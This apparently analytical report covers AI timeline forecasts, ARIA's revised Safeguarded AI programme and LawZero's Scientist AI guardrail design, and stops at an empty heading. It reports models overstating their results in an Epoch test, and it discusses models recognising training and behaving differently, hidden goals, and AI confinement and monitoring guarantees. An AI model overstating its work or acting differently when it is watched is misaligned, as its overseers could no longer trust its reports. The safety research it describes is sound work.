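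Nobody knows which horizon would correspond to transformative AI, so none of these dates is a forecast of it. The AI Futures Project is unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough even for an Automated Coder. METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out a related weakness in the group's forecasting model. One parameter, which sets whether successive doublings get easier or harder, could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The trend is good evidence that AI is improving quickly at a certain kind of task, but it can't show whether transformative AI is two or twenty years away.

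For this reason the AI Futures Project now prefers to forecast with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version of this forecast assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. In August, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives about May 2028. But estimates of current uplift vary widely. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an April survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

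### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Most of the shortest AI timelines depend on a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI. The strongest evidence that the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, though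 METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

With models from all developers included, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. METR says this may be because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, or because its earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is an artefact.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the most important step in the argument. METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible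 interpretations.

Several forecasters changed their minds because of METR's assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's numbers give a similar figure, 1.74 (2^0.8), if AI accounts for 80% of one doubling. Lifland and colleagues consider this speedup much more significant than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power, which extra labour doesn't supply.

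Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. Projecting the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which experiments are worth running) gave July or September 2027. Projecting how much faster Anthropic's employees say they work gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their own model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs also had to match a slower pace in May.

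Most of these dates draw on the same METR assessment or on Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. In August, three methods had also agreed on dates for the Automated Coder, which the group found mildly encouraging. Less than three months later, the group had to explain a speed-up that even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance.

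A small experiment gives more direct evidence. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the experiment compared two generations of AI, it does not measure how much people gain from having AI at all. It also covered only a single, easily measured task.

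### The evidence for a slower arrival

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported that its internal data showed no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). The lab's index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

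In an interview published on 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements can be true. AI may have begun to make a difference after the October data ended, or it may do a large share of the work while further progress gets harder, leaving the overall rate unchanged. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave an overall impression. Even so, his interview makes DeepMind weaker evidence against acceleration.

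Epoch AI, a research group, tested a harder part of the job in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It gave models thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence that they could invent one. The test covers only one method and models improve quickly, but a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to invent such methods routinely.

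METR's November evaluation found a similar weakness. According to Newsroom America, METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on work that a computer can mark, such as coding and mathematics, but have more trouble where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. By contrast, the AI Futures Project reports that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste in preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, but those tests also used tasks with checkable answers.

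In provable safety, AI might therefore take over the search for proofs well before it could take over the auditing of world models.

A more basic objection from some researchers is that current methods may not lead to general intelligence at all. In a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026). Voss names diminishing returns from hardware and a shortage of good training data among the reasons. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark, argued in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had delayed AGI by five to ten years.

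These objections are serious, but they are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. A researcher could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect AGI by 2030, if somebody finds the missing idea. The survey is also more than 20 months old, and Todd found that AI experts underestimated progress over much of that time.

METR's simpler model gives a later date. It has eight parameters, while the AI Futures Project's has 33, and it predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. The note presenting the model appeared in February 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so its author may now expect an earlier date. The August forecast from Halstead, one of the AI Futures forecasters, left a 20% chance that even the Automated Coder would not exist by January 2035, partly because of unknown obstacles that such models leave out.

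### The probabilities side by side

If the AI Futures Project is right, the pilots that Safeguarded AI originally planned for the end of 2027 would have arrived at about the same time as, or after, AI that can replace human AI researchers. Legg gives about a two-in-three chance that a weaker kind of AI will arrive in the same period. On Hassabis's forecast, the pilots would have had about one or two years to influence how people use AGI. On METR's simpler model, they would have had about four or five years before near-complete automation of AI research. These forecasts leave it uncertain whether a schedule ending in 2027 would be early enough.

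The table understates the case for later dates because the AAAI survey asked about a method and gives no probabilities by year. "At least" means that the forecaster gave the probability for a date up to a year before the end of the period. Halstead's figures predate the November forecasts, which Halstead co-wrote and which place a more demanding milestone earlier.

| Source | Threshold | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
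|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Over 50%, provisionally 65% | No figure | No figure |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026, if nobody deliberately slows AI down | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely (over 50%) | No figure | No figure |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026, on the same condition | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% | No figure | No figure |
| Halstead, in the AI Futures Project update of August 2026, if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible | Automated Coder | No figure | At least 60% | At least 80% |
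| METR's simpler model, February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated | No figure | No figure | No probability; predicted for about 2032 |

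## Why did Safeguarded AI change its plan?

In autumn 2025 Dalrymple concluded that AI was improving too quickly for the schedule he had published that April. Over the following months ARIA cancelled the £18m machine-learning award and dropped the planned pilots in settings such as power grids, and Dalrymple handed the programme to a new director. A revised thesis followed in May 2026, with cybersecurity as the first application. The programme still ends in late 2027.

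### The end of the machine-learning award

The competition for the machine-learning award was well advanced by September 2025. In its first call for this strand, ARIA (2025) had offered up to five teams a total of £1m, and those teams then had three and a half months to write full proposals. Anyone else could apply until 1 October. Dalrymple planned to interview a shortlist in November and announce the winner in December, so that work could start in the new year.

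ARIA stopped the competition shortly before the deadline. In ARIA's interview of 28 November 2025, Dalrymple recalled telling two colleagues, one of them the agency's chief technology officer, that he would more likely than not select nobody. The technology officer asked why they didn't stop right away. Dalrymple hadn't realised they could stop so late, and he quickly agreed. The chief executive approved the decision on a call.

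Dalrymple said the award had lost much of its value because he now expected many of the capabilities it was supposed to produce to arrive soon "by default", meaning that AI companies would develop them anyway. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements had also exceeded his expectations. He said he was reacting to a trend across four or five models. Weak applications can't have been the main reason, since no final proposals had been judged when the plan changed.

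A year later, this forecast looks right for proof search. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's agents proved that the core encryption code of the messaging app Signal meets its security specification, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026). But the award also covered world models that experts can audit and controllers that come with a certificate. The Signal proofs are no evidence about either, and AI companies probably have less reason to work on those models and controllers than on software.

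General progress in AI also doesn't provide the secure non-profit that Dalrymple had wanted as a safeguard against malicious users. Under the new plan, ARIA will release its tools as open source and hopes AI companies will train their models on them. Dalrymple argued in the interview that both sides gain, since models that are better at proving things make the tools more useful. He may be right, and this would help his forecast come true, but it doesn't address the worry about malicious users.

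### From power grids to cybersecurity

Dalrymple also widened the purpose of the tooling strand. It was originally meant for cyber-physical systems, which are physical equipment controlled by software, such as the batteries in the grid example. In the November interview, he described a toolkit that would also cover ordinary software, computer hardware, groups of AI agents and less formal kinds of knowledge.

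Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals over dedicated wires but now often use the internet, which exposes them to attack. He argued for starting there because the programme had to be useful sooner, with less time before AI changes society, and because a software team learns quickly whether something works. People will also need good tools for overseeing AI as it takes over longer research and engineering tasks.

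The physical applications were still in the plan at this point. University of Oxford (2025) had announced the nine teams that ARIA funded for the first phase, in fields including infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. In early 2026 ARIA dropped the second phase, which was meant to produce the pilots. It let the nine projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well.

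In SAILS, one of the nine projects, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of those chains and picked out the most promising uses. The next step in the original plan was to turn such groundwork into a product with a certificate. The team is now looking to industrial partners for that.

ARIA's reason for dropping the second phase differed from Dalrymple's for cancelling the award. Faster AI progress would, if anything, make a certified grid controller easier to build. But ARIA had wanted the pilots to demonstrate a safer way of releasing powerful AI, in which customers get narrow products with guarantees instead of a chat interface that will attempt almost anything. This could change what AI companies do only if they hadn't already released their most dangerous systems to the public. ARIA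 had thought that "dual-use" AI, which is as useful for attacks as for legitimate work, might stay off the open market, but by 2026, it wrote, progress had falsified that hypothesis.

This is a fair reason to doubt that the pilots would have changed how AI companies behave, but a weaker reason to abandon the pilots, because a grid operator still needs to know whether a controller is safe, whatever other products are available.

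Around the same time, Dalrymple decided to become the programme's technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, succeeded him as director. ARIA also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, a US military research programme that built verified software able to withstand expert attackers. Her background suited the turn to cybersecurity, but Dalrymple had proposed the firewall before she took over. ARIA still listed Ammann as director in mid-October 2026. On 2 December, its programme page listed neither Ammann nor any other director among the staff, without explanation.

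### The thesis of May 2026

Ammann opens the revised thesis with two changes in the world since 2024. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18m from machine learning to tooling. It had also become less likely that an international consensus would form in time that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. Dalrymple does not mention the second change in the interview.

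Resilience here means that society's important systems keep working when someone attacks them or when AI makes mistakes. It requires less cooperation than gatekeeping does. A gatekeeper protects the public only if the developers of dangerous AI use one, and a single developer who refuses can undo much of the benefit. But a hospital that installs a verified login server is safer even if no one else installs one.

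The published amounts add up to more than the programme's budget, which is still £59m. ARIA had already offered £14.2m for software and interfaces, £3.4m for research on collective decisions and £5.4m for the first phase of applications. The £18m for tooling and the £22m that ARIA has since committed to cybersecurity bring the total to £63m, not counting funding for the theorists. Either ARIA spent less than it offered in some calls or some of these amounts overlap.

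#### Tools for fleets of AI agents

Most proof software assumes a human user who works on one file at a time. Ammann expects the main users to be large groups of AI agents working in parallel, on models and proofs perhaps thousands of times larger than today's. The new design therefore resembles a database more than a text editor:

1. Each agent works on its own copy of the model, so that it doesn't have to wait for the others.
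2. An agent that wants to add a result submits a proof with it, and the database accepts the result only if the proof passes the checker.
3. The database merges the agents' work. If two changes conflict, it identifies the rule they break together.
4. After a change, the checker redoes only the proofs that the change affects.

In the grid example, engineers might discover that a generator's chance of failing within the hour is 1 in 900 rather than 1 in 1,000. Each of the 45 pairs would then have at most a 1 in 810,000 chance of failing together, so the blackout risk would be at most 1 in 18,000, still within the limit. The checker would redo this arithmetic but would not recheck the much larger list of bounds on the neural network's behaviour.

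Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the mathematical basis of most business databases today. People would mainly write and review specifications and assumptions, using interfaces that highlight edge cases and hidden assumptions. If this works, a small team could supervise a much larger number of agents. The database looks achievable because it combines existing techniques. It's much less clear that a few people can review specifications as fast as the agents can produce proofs.

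#### The end date and the question about 2030

Ammann kept the programme's closing date at the end of 2027. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the tooling money and still had some left for applications. Cybersecurity comes first, then hardware, and eventually physical systems such as energy and transport. Ammann leaves open whether ARIA will hold another applications call in 2027. Teams chosen that year would have less than 12 months, so any return to power grids within this programme would be brief.

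She expects the most important uses to come from other people after the programme ends. This makes one of her open questions especially important, which is whether ARIA should assume that frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030", meaning that people can still direct them. A proof checker offers no protection if an AI helps draft a specification and leaves something out without saying so. The new plan relies on AI for much more of the work than the old one did, and ARIA expects most of the benefits from 2028 onwards. By then, on several of the forecasts in the previous section, AI would be doing research that people can hardly follow.

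### A schedule without fixed products

In its £20m cybersecurity call of 20 May 2026, ARIA fixed the dates but left most of the products open. The 2025 schedule had fixed both. Teams now choose a new target every eight weeks, based on what AI can prove by then.

Each cycle has three parts:

| Weeks | Who works | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Building team | Builds a piece of software, or part of one, and proves that it meets a published specification |
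| 7 | Independent attack team | Tries to break it and reports what worked |
| 8 | Building team and ARIA | Study the report and agree on the next target |

The attack team can watch the builders throughout the first six weeks, so it starts week 7 with its attacks prepared. ARIA required the team to be independent of all the builders.

The call was also much faster than the machine-learning competition. Proposals were limited to five pages instead of 50, and work was due to start on 1 September, about three and a half months after the call opened. For the machine-learning strand, the planned gap between the first call and the start of work was nine months.

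These projects must finish by the end of November 2027, 65 weeks after they start. That is just enough time for eight cycles, but ARIA also planned breaks for a workshop after the third cycle and a showcase at the end, so seven seems more realistic. Each building team would have two to four people and about £2.5m to £3.5m. ARIA expected computing to cost up to £200,000 per cycle on average, or up to £1.4m over seven cycles. That is roughly half of a typical award, a large share for a field whose main expense used to be expert labour.

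#### What a team might prove in one cycle

One of ARIA's example targets involves WireGuard, a program that creates encrypted connections between computers. Many organisations use it to link their devices into a private network. They also need a "control plane", which decides which devices may contact each other and hands out the keys. A verified control plane would obey a rule like this:

At every moment, device *a* can reach device *b* only if *a* is enrolled and the policy allows *a* to reach *b*.

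The builders first prove that the rule holds for an empty network. They then prove that each operation (enrolling a device, replacing a key, changing the policy and removing a device) preserves it. By induction, the rule holds after any sequence of these operations. The proof doesn't require modelling probabilities, weather or human behaviour, which is the main reason a team can hope to finish something useful in six weeks.

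The attackers then look for what the proof leaves out. Suppose the specification treats the removal of a device as instantaneous, but the other devices take a minute to receive the update. A stolen laptop could use that minute to read confidential files, so the network would be insecure even though the proof was correct. In week 8 the builders could add the delay to their model and try to prove a stronger version of the rule. Attack weeks thus test whether the specification describes the real system well enough, which no proof checker can do.

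ARIA also asked for a series of increasingly ambitious targets. For SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to remote servers, a team might start with the code that reads incoming messages and checks passwords or keys. It could then add the code that manages several channels at once, and finally deliver a complete server that organisations can install in place of their current one. Each step would be useful even if slow AI progress kept the team from reaching the next, and the team could skip a step if AI improved quickly.

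Short cycles have drawbacks too. They favour problems that divide neatly into six-week pieces, and a team might keep choosing easy targets to avoid an embarrassing report. Operators of critical infrastructure take much longer than eight weeks to install new software, so the final cycle leaves no time for adoption, which ARIA describes as the ultimate test of success.

The biggest improvement over the 2025 schedule may be that the builders don't have to wait for ARIA's modelling language. In her letter inviting applications, SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann encouraged teams to use whatever AI and tools they could get, so a late specification can no longer delay the applications. But the language may arrive after the teams meant to test it have got used to something else.

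### The teams and the open call

By mid-October 2026 ARIA had announced eight projects, and it has since said their funding totals £22m. The projects cover software and hardware, with goals ranging from confining AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The May call had planned to fund three to six building teams and one attack team with £20m, so ARIA evidently found more good proposals than it expected.

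The larger number of projects puts more pressure on the attack team. ARIA had expected the team to work with three to five building teams at a time, on a budget of £2m to £3m. If all or nearly all of the eight projects build something, the attackers will have to examine about twice as many systems in the same week. Unless ARIA has enlarged the attack team or staggered the cycles, each attack will be less thorough, and a good result will be weaker evidence that a system is secure.

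If the teams started on time, the first cycle ended in late October and the second will end just before Christmas. ARIA's page of 2 December includes no results from any team. This isn't surprising after one complete cycle, but it means nobody outside the programme can yet tell whether the new schedule works.

The May call said from the start that builders could apply after the first deadline, until the end of 2026 or early 2027, so the autumn round doesn't by itself suggest that ARIA had failed to fill its places. ARIA first planned to review late applications about once a month, then changed this to once a quarter. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, the autumn round opened on 4 September and closed on 31 October, and applicants were to hear the result on 30 November. ARIA warned that a round might produce no awards. In mid-November it had not yet set dates for the next round.

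Teams that join late get less time. A team that heard back on 30 November and signed its contract within the usual four weeks could start around the new year, with 11 months left, enough for five cycles and some breaks. A team from another quarterly round might have time for only four cycles. Late teams are still worth funding if AI keeps improving, because they would work with better models, but they would have little time to persuade anyone to use their results.

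### What became of the 2025 milestones

All five milestones that Dalrymple published in 2025 have since been changed or dropped, and there is no public sign that the teams met any of the three whose deadlines have passed.

| Due date | Milestone in the 2025 plan | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Machine-learning organisation approves the requirements for the software and interfaces | Meaningless. ARIA never appointed the organisation |
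| July 2026 | ARIA narrows the applications to between two and four | Replaced. ARIA selected cybersecurity teams that summer instead |
| September 2026 | Theorists hand over the full specification of the language | No public sign of it |
| August or September 2027 | Software and interface teams finish their work and hand the code to the machine-learning organisation | The work continues, but the organisation that was to maintain the code doesn't exist |
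| End of 2027 | Application teams deliver products or pilots in physical domains | Replaced. Cybersecurity teams finish at the end of November 2027 |

The language specification was the most important of the five. In August 2026, a month before the specification was due, ARIA listed 15 of its 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed, including one on the language's core representation and Kosoy's work on learning theory. A closed project may have finished, so closure is weak evidence about the quality of the work. But on 24 September, ARIA's *Funded projects* still described the specification, a single dissertation-length document, as an intended output. The December page doesn't announce it either.

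The theorists may have passed a version to the software teams privately, and funders are often slow to update their websites. But Ammann's thesis repeats the aim of producing a reference definition and gives no date. The simplest explanation is that the deadline stopped mattering once the applications no longer depended on it.

Two milestones relied on the missing machine-learning organisation, and ARIA has replaced only part of what it was supposed to do. For the May 2026 approval, Ammann's thesis now lists the features the software should have, so the software teams have at least some guidance. ARIA also says the teams' contracts, funding and objectives haven't changed. The 2027 hand-over is a bigger problem. Somebody has to fix bugs in the proof checker, keep the documentation up to date and decide which changes to accept, or the tools will soon become unusable. Ammann lists the maintenance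 and governance of the open-source code among the questions she hasn't settled. With about nine months to go, the programme hasn't announced a replacement for the organisation that was going to do this work.

### A response to evidence or a retreat?

The first argument for the change is timing. In 2026 a new non-profit would have had to hire staff, secure offices and computers, and start research on four hard problems while AI companies with far larger budgets made rapid progress on some of them. Paying for results that others will soon produce for free is a waste of public money, and Dalrymple deserves credit for stopping an £18m award he had spent months preparing, which research funders rarely do.

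The threat from AI had also become more concrete. The cybersecurity call cites two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Claude Mythos Preview found one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. A proof can rule out a whole class of such bugs at once. Ammann argues in SoTA Letters that finding and fixing them one at a time is a losing strategy, because attackers and defenders benefit about equally from better bug-finding, but defenders also have to install every fix, often on old systems they can't easily switch off.

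The case that this is a retreat rests on the programme's own descriptions of its aims. In June 2025 Dalrymple still wanted to provide safety guarantees for transformative AI. He imagined a secure facility that would contain the most capable systems while people used them to make narrower, certified products. A year later, the aim was to have fleets of AI agents check critical systems. The programme no longer aims to contain the most capable AI and instead uses it as a tool. Over the summer of 2026 ARIA also moved the programme from its "Mathematics for Safe AI" research theme to "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

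Secure software blocks only some of the ways AI could cause a disaster. ARIA estimates that attacks that rely purely on faulty code account for 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest involve methods such as tricking employees or tampering with suppliers, which proofs about code cannot prevent. Verified software also doesn't stop an AI system from persuading people to do something harmful or misusing access that its owner deliberately gave it.

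The retreat isn't complete, however. Two of the six example targets in the call are meant to restrain AI systems, and at least one funded project deals with confining AI agents. One example is software that gives each agent unforgeable permissions for particular files, tools and network connections. The designers assume that somebody has already taken control of the agent, and aim to prove that it still can't exceed its permissions. Another would route every output of an AI model through a series of checks, with a proof that no output can bypass them.

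Neither would be a gatekeeper in the original sense. In the grid example, a permission system could prove that the AI can control only its own batteries, not the generators, but it couldn't prove that the AI keeps 140 MW in reserve, because that proof requires a world model. An agent with permission to run the batteries could still cause a blackout with them. ARIA acknowledges this limit in its example about outputs, where the proof would show that every output passes through the checks, but not that the checks are good.

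Changing the schedule was sensible, and the evidence since November 2025 has mostly supported it. But the new plan also retreats from the original aim, and Ammann comes close to admitting this in the thesis by giving up on a timely consensus about gatekeepers. Whether ARIA could have done better depends on whether any government or AI company would have taken a successful pilot in 2027 seriously.

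Dalrymple's argument against the machine-learning award, that a public funder shouldn't pay for what AI companies will do anyway, also applies to the work that replaced it. The Signal proofs are a problem for ARIA because its call suggests cryptographic code as a target. In 2024 Dalrymple left verified software out of the main applications call on similar grounds, since AI researchers already believed in it. ARIA's best defence is that companies will choose famous, self-contained code and neglect both the dull components that keep a water company's network running and the work of persuading the water company to install them. That defence can hold only if the funded teams choose those components as their targets.

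## What have other provable-safety efforts planned and revised?

Several people who worked with Dalrymple on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also have their own plans. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit developing a new kind of AI model. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 for AI that provably cannot cause harm. Tegmark now works on verified software with the Beneficial AI Foundation. Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber drew up a list of projects in 2024. Atlas Computing, a non-profit that grew out of the same early plan as ARIA's programme, develops tools for writing specifications.

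### LawZero and Scientist AI

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to build "Scientist AI", a model that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. One use is as a guardrail for another AI. Scientist AI estimates the probability that the other AI's proposed action would cause harm, and software blocks the action if the probability is too high.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, trace much of the danger of current AI to how companies train it. Models first learn to imitate people, who have goals such as staying alive. Developers then reward the answers that people like, which can encourage flattery and deception. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a design that avoids both:

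1. Software rewrites the training text so that claims become records of who made them. "The grid can survive a heatwave" becomes "an engineer wrote in May that the grid can survive a heatwave", which is true even if the engineer was wrong. Only measurements, completed calculations and proved statements enter as facts.
2. A neural network learns to explain these records. One candidate explanation of the engineer's claim must be that the grid really can survive a heatwave, so the network has to estimate how likely that is. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data and starting assumptions.
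3. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail asks the network how much the release would raise the chance of a harm that people have described in ordinary language.

The guardrail measures the increase in log-odds:

Δ = logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold), where logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The guardrail withholds the answer if Δ reaches a chosen threshold. If advice to a grid operator would raise the chance of a blackout from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, Δ is about 2.3, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the advice. The rule works only if withholding the answer is safe. If doing nothing could also cause a blackout, the designers need a safe default, like the backup controller in the earlier example.

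Training must also not depend on the effects of the network's answers, a condition that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. For instance, a forecast of a bank run can cause one. If developers rewarded the network when its published forecasts came true, they might teach it to cause the events it predicts. LawZero's design therefore trains the network on a fixed set of data. Developers can add news of the bank run only in a later round of training, as ordinary evidence.

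### How the probabilistic bound differs from a proof

The central theorem of the 2026 paper bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous network:

P(dangerous network) ≤ *C* × *R*.

A network counts as dangerous if, even with its guardrail, it raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed limit. Bengio and colleagues group all possible networks by how well they fit the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training starts, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

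The theorem follows in a few lines from these definitions, so its practical value depends on how small *R* and *C* are, and nobody can compute either directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires its guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each user. If 1% of networks make each mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

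The calculation depends almost entirely on the mistakes being independent. One blind spot, such as a failure to recognise a certain kind of manipulation, could cause all 10,000 mistakes, and the share would then be closer to 1 in 100. Bengio and colleagues give the calculation only for a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. An appendix also allows for shared causes, noting that dangerous networks could be much less rare if harmful errors coincide with kinds of error that are common among networks of similar quality. Nobody can put a useful number on the bound until someone estimates how often that happens.

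Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* is small because nothing in training points towards harmful outcomes. This removes an obvious cause of dangerous goals, but outsiders would find it hard to confirm from a network's behaviour that it was trained this way. A network might also develop a hidden goal by accident. They answer that such a network would have to keep up a coordinated pattern of errors or reveal its goal in the system's written explanations, but concede that it could hold beliefs it can't put into words.

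A small program can check the grid controller's proof certificate, which covers that particular controller on every input in the modelled range. LawZero's theorem instead concerns the odds that a training process goes wrong. Even with good values for *R* and *C*, it wouldn't certify the particular network in use or give an outsider a certificate to check. Testers could refute a low estimate of *R* by finding many dangerous networks in one group, but finding none wouldn't confirm the estimate.

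Small risks can also add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.01 and the increases accumulated, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold, even though every answer had passed a threshold of 1. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume, or check separately, that an ideal reasoner's guardrail would keep the total within the limit. They also measure harm by that reasoner's probabilities, not by real outcomes. If the data contain no hint of a hazard, both the reasoner and the network will miss it, just as the imaginary grid model missed the overvoltage.

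Scientist AI offers a weaker guarantee but could cover far more situations. It doesn't require anyone to write equations for power lines or human behaviour, so it could assess a chatbot's advice as well as a battery controller. That seems a reasonable trade as long as nobody mistakes the bound for a proof. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case excludes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and larger systems that use the network to act.

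### LawZero's stages, money and results

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues adopted "anytime preparedness". Because nobody knows when AGI will arrive, they planned to work on quick solutions and ambitious ones in parallel, so that the best available protection keeps improving. This addresses a weakness in ARIA's 2025 schedule, which included no smaller product to use if powerful AI came early.

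LawZero's *Research* page describes a "multi-step pathway to safe advanced AI" but gives no date for any step. The 2026 paper's list of future work has no dates either, though it includes such basic tasks as estimating *R* for specific threats and finding an efficient way to approximate the ideal reasoner.

Bengio expected LawZero's initial $30m to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), which means until about December 2026. The Gates Foundation added a grant in August 2025. In February 2026 Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Seven months later the two governments committed up to C$300m, according to LawZero (2026). The full amount would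 be more than twice Safeguarded AI's budget.

LawZero plans to spend the new money on researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computers in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). The computers are central to the plan because Bengio and colleagues expect the network's answers to approach those of the ideal reasoner as computing power grows, but they can't yet say how much a useful guardrail needs. To judge the plans of the best commercial models, LawZero may need a model that represents the world about as well as those models do.

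LawZero also has to grow quickly. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that it had 15 staff at its launch and about 40 in July 2026, and that its co-president, Sam Ramadori, hoped for 100 within a year. Dalrymple had decided in 2025 that a new non-profit doing similar research would probably lose its race with AI companies. Canada and Germany are taking the risk that ARIA declined, but with more money and an existing organisation.

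The near-term aim has narrowed. The 2025 paper proposed three uses for Scientist AI: helping scientists, guarding other AI systems, and helping researchers build superintelligence more safely. By July 2026 the immediate goal was a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, told Patriquin that several routes to a final product were open, perhaps including a rival to ChatGPT. LawZero is also researching extensions of Scientist AI that can act, but its safety theorem doesn't cover them.

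LawZero's published results from 2026 include the theorem and a set of experiments on other developers' models. The researchers disturbed a language model's internal activity while it read one sentence of a text, either by switching parts of the model off or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence had been affected. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch parts of a network off during training, so a model might recognise that it is in training and behave differently. The finding strengthens the case against relying on behavioural tests, but it doesn't bring Scientist AI much closer. The 2026 paper sets requirements for the software that rewrites the training text, but it doesn't supply a finished algorithm.

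### Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction

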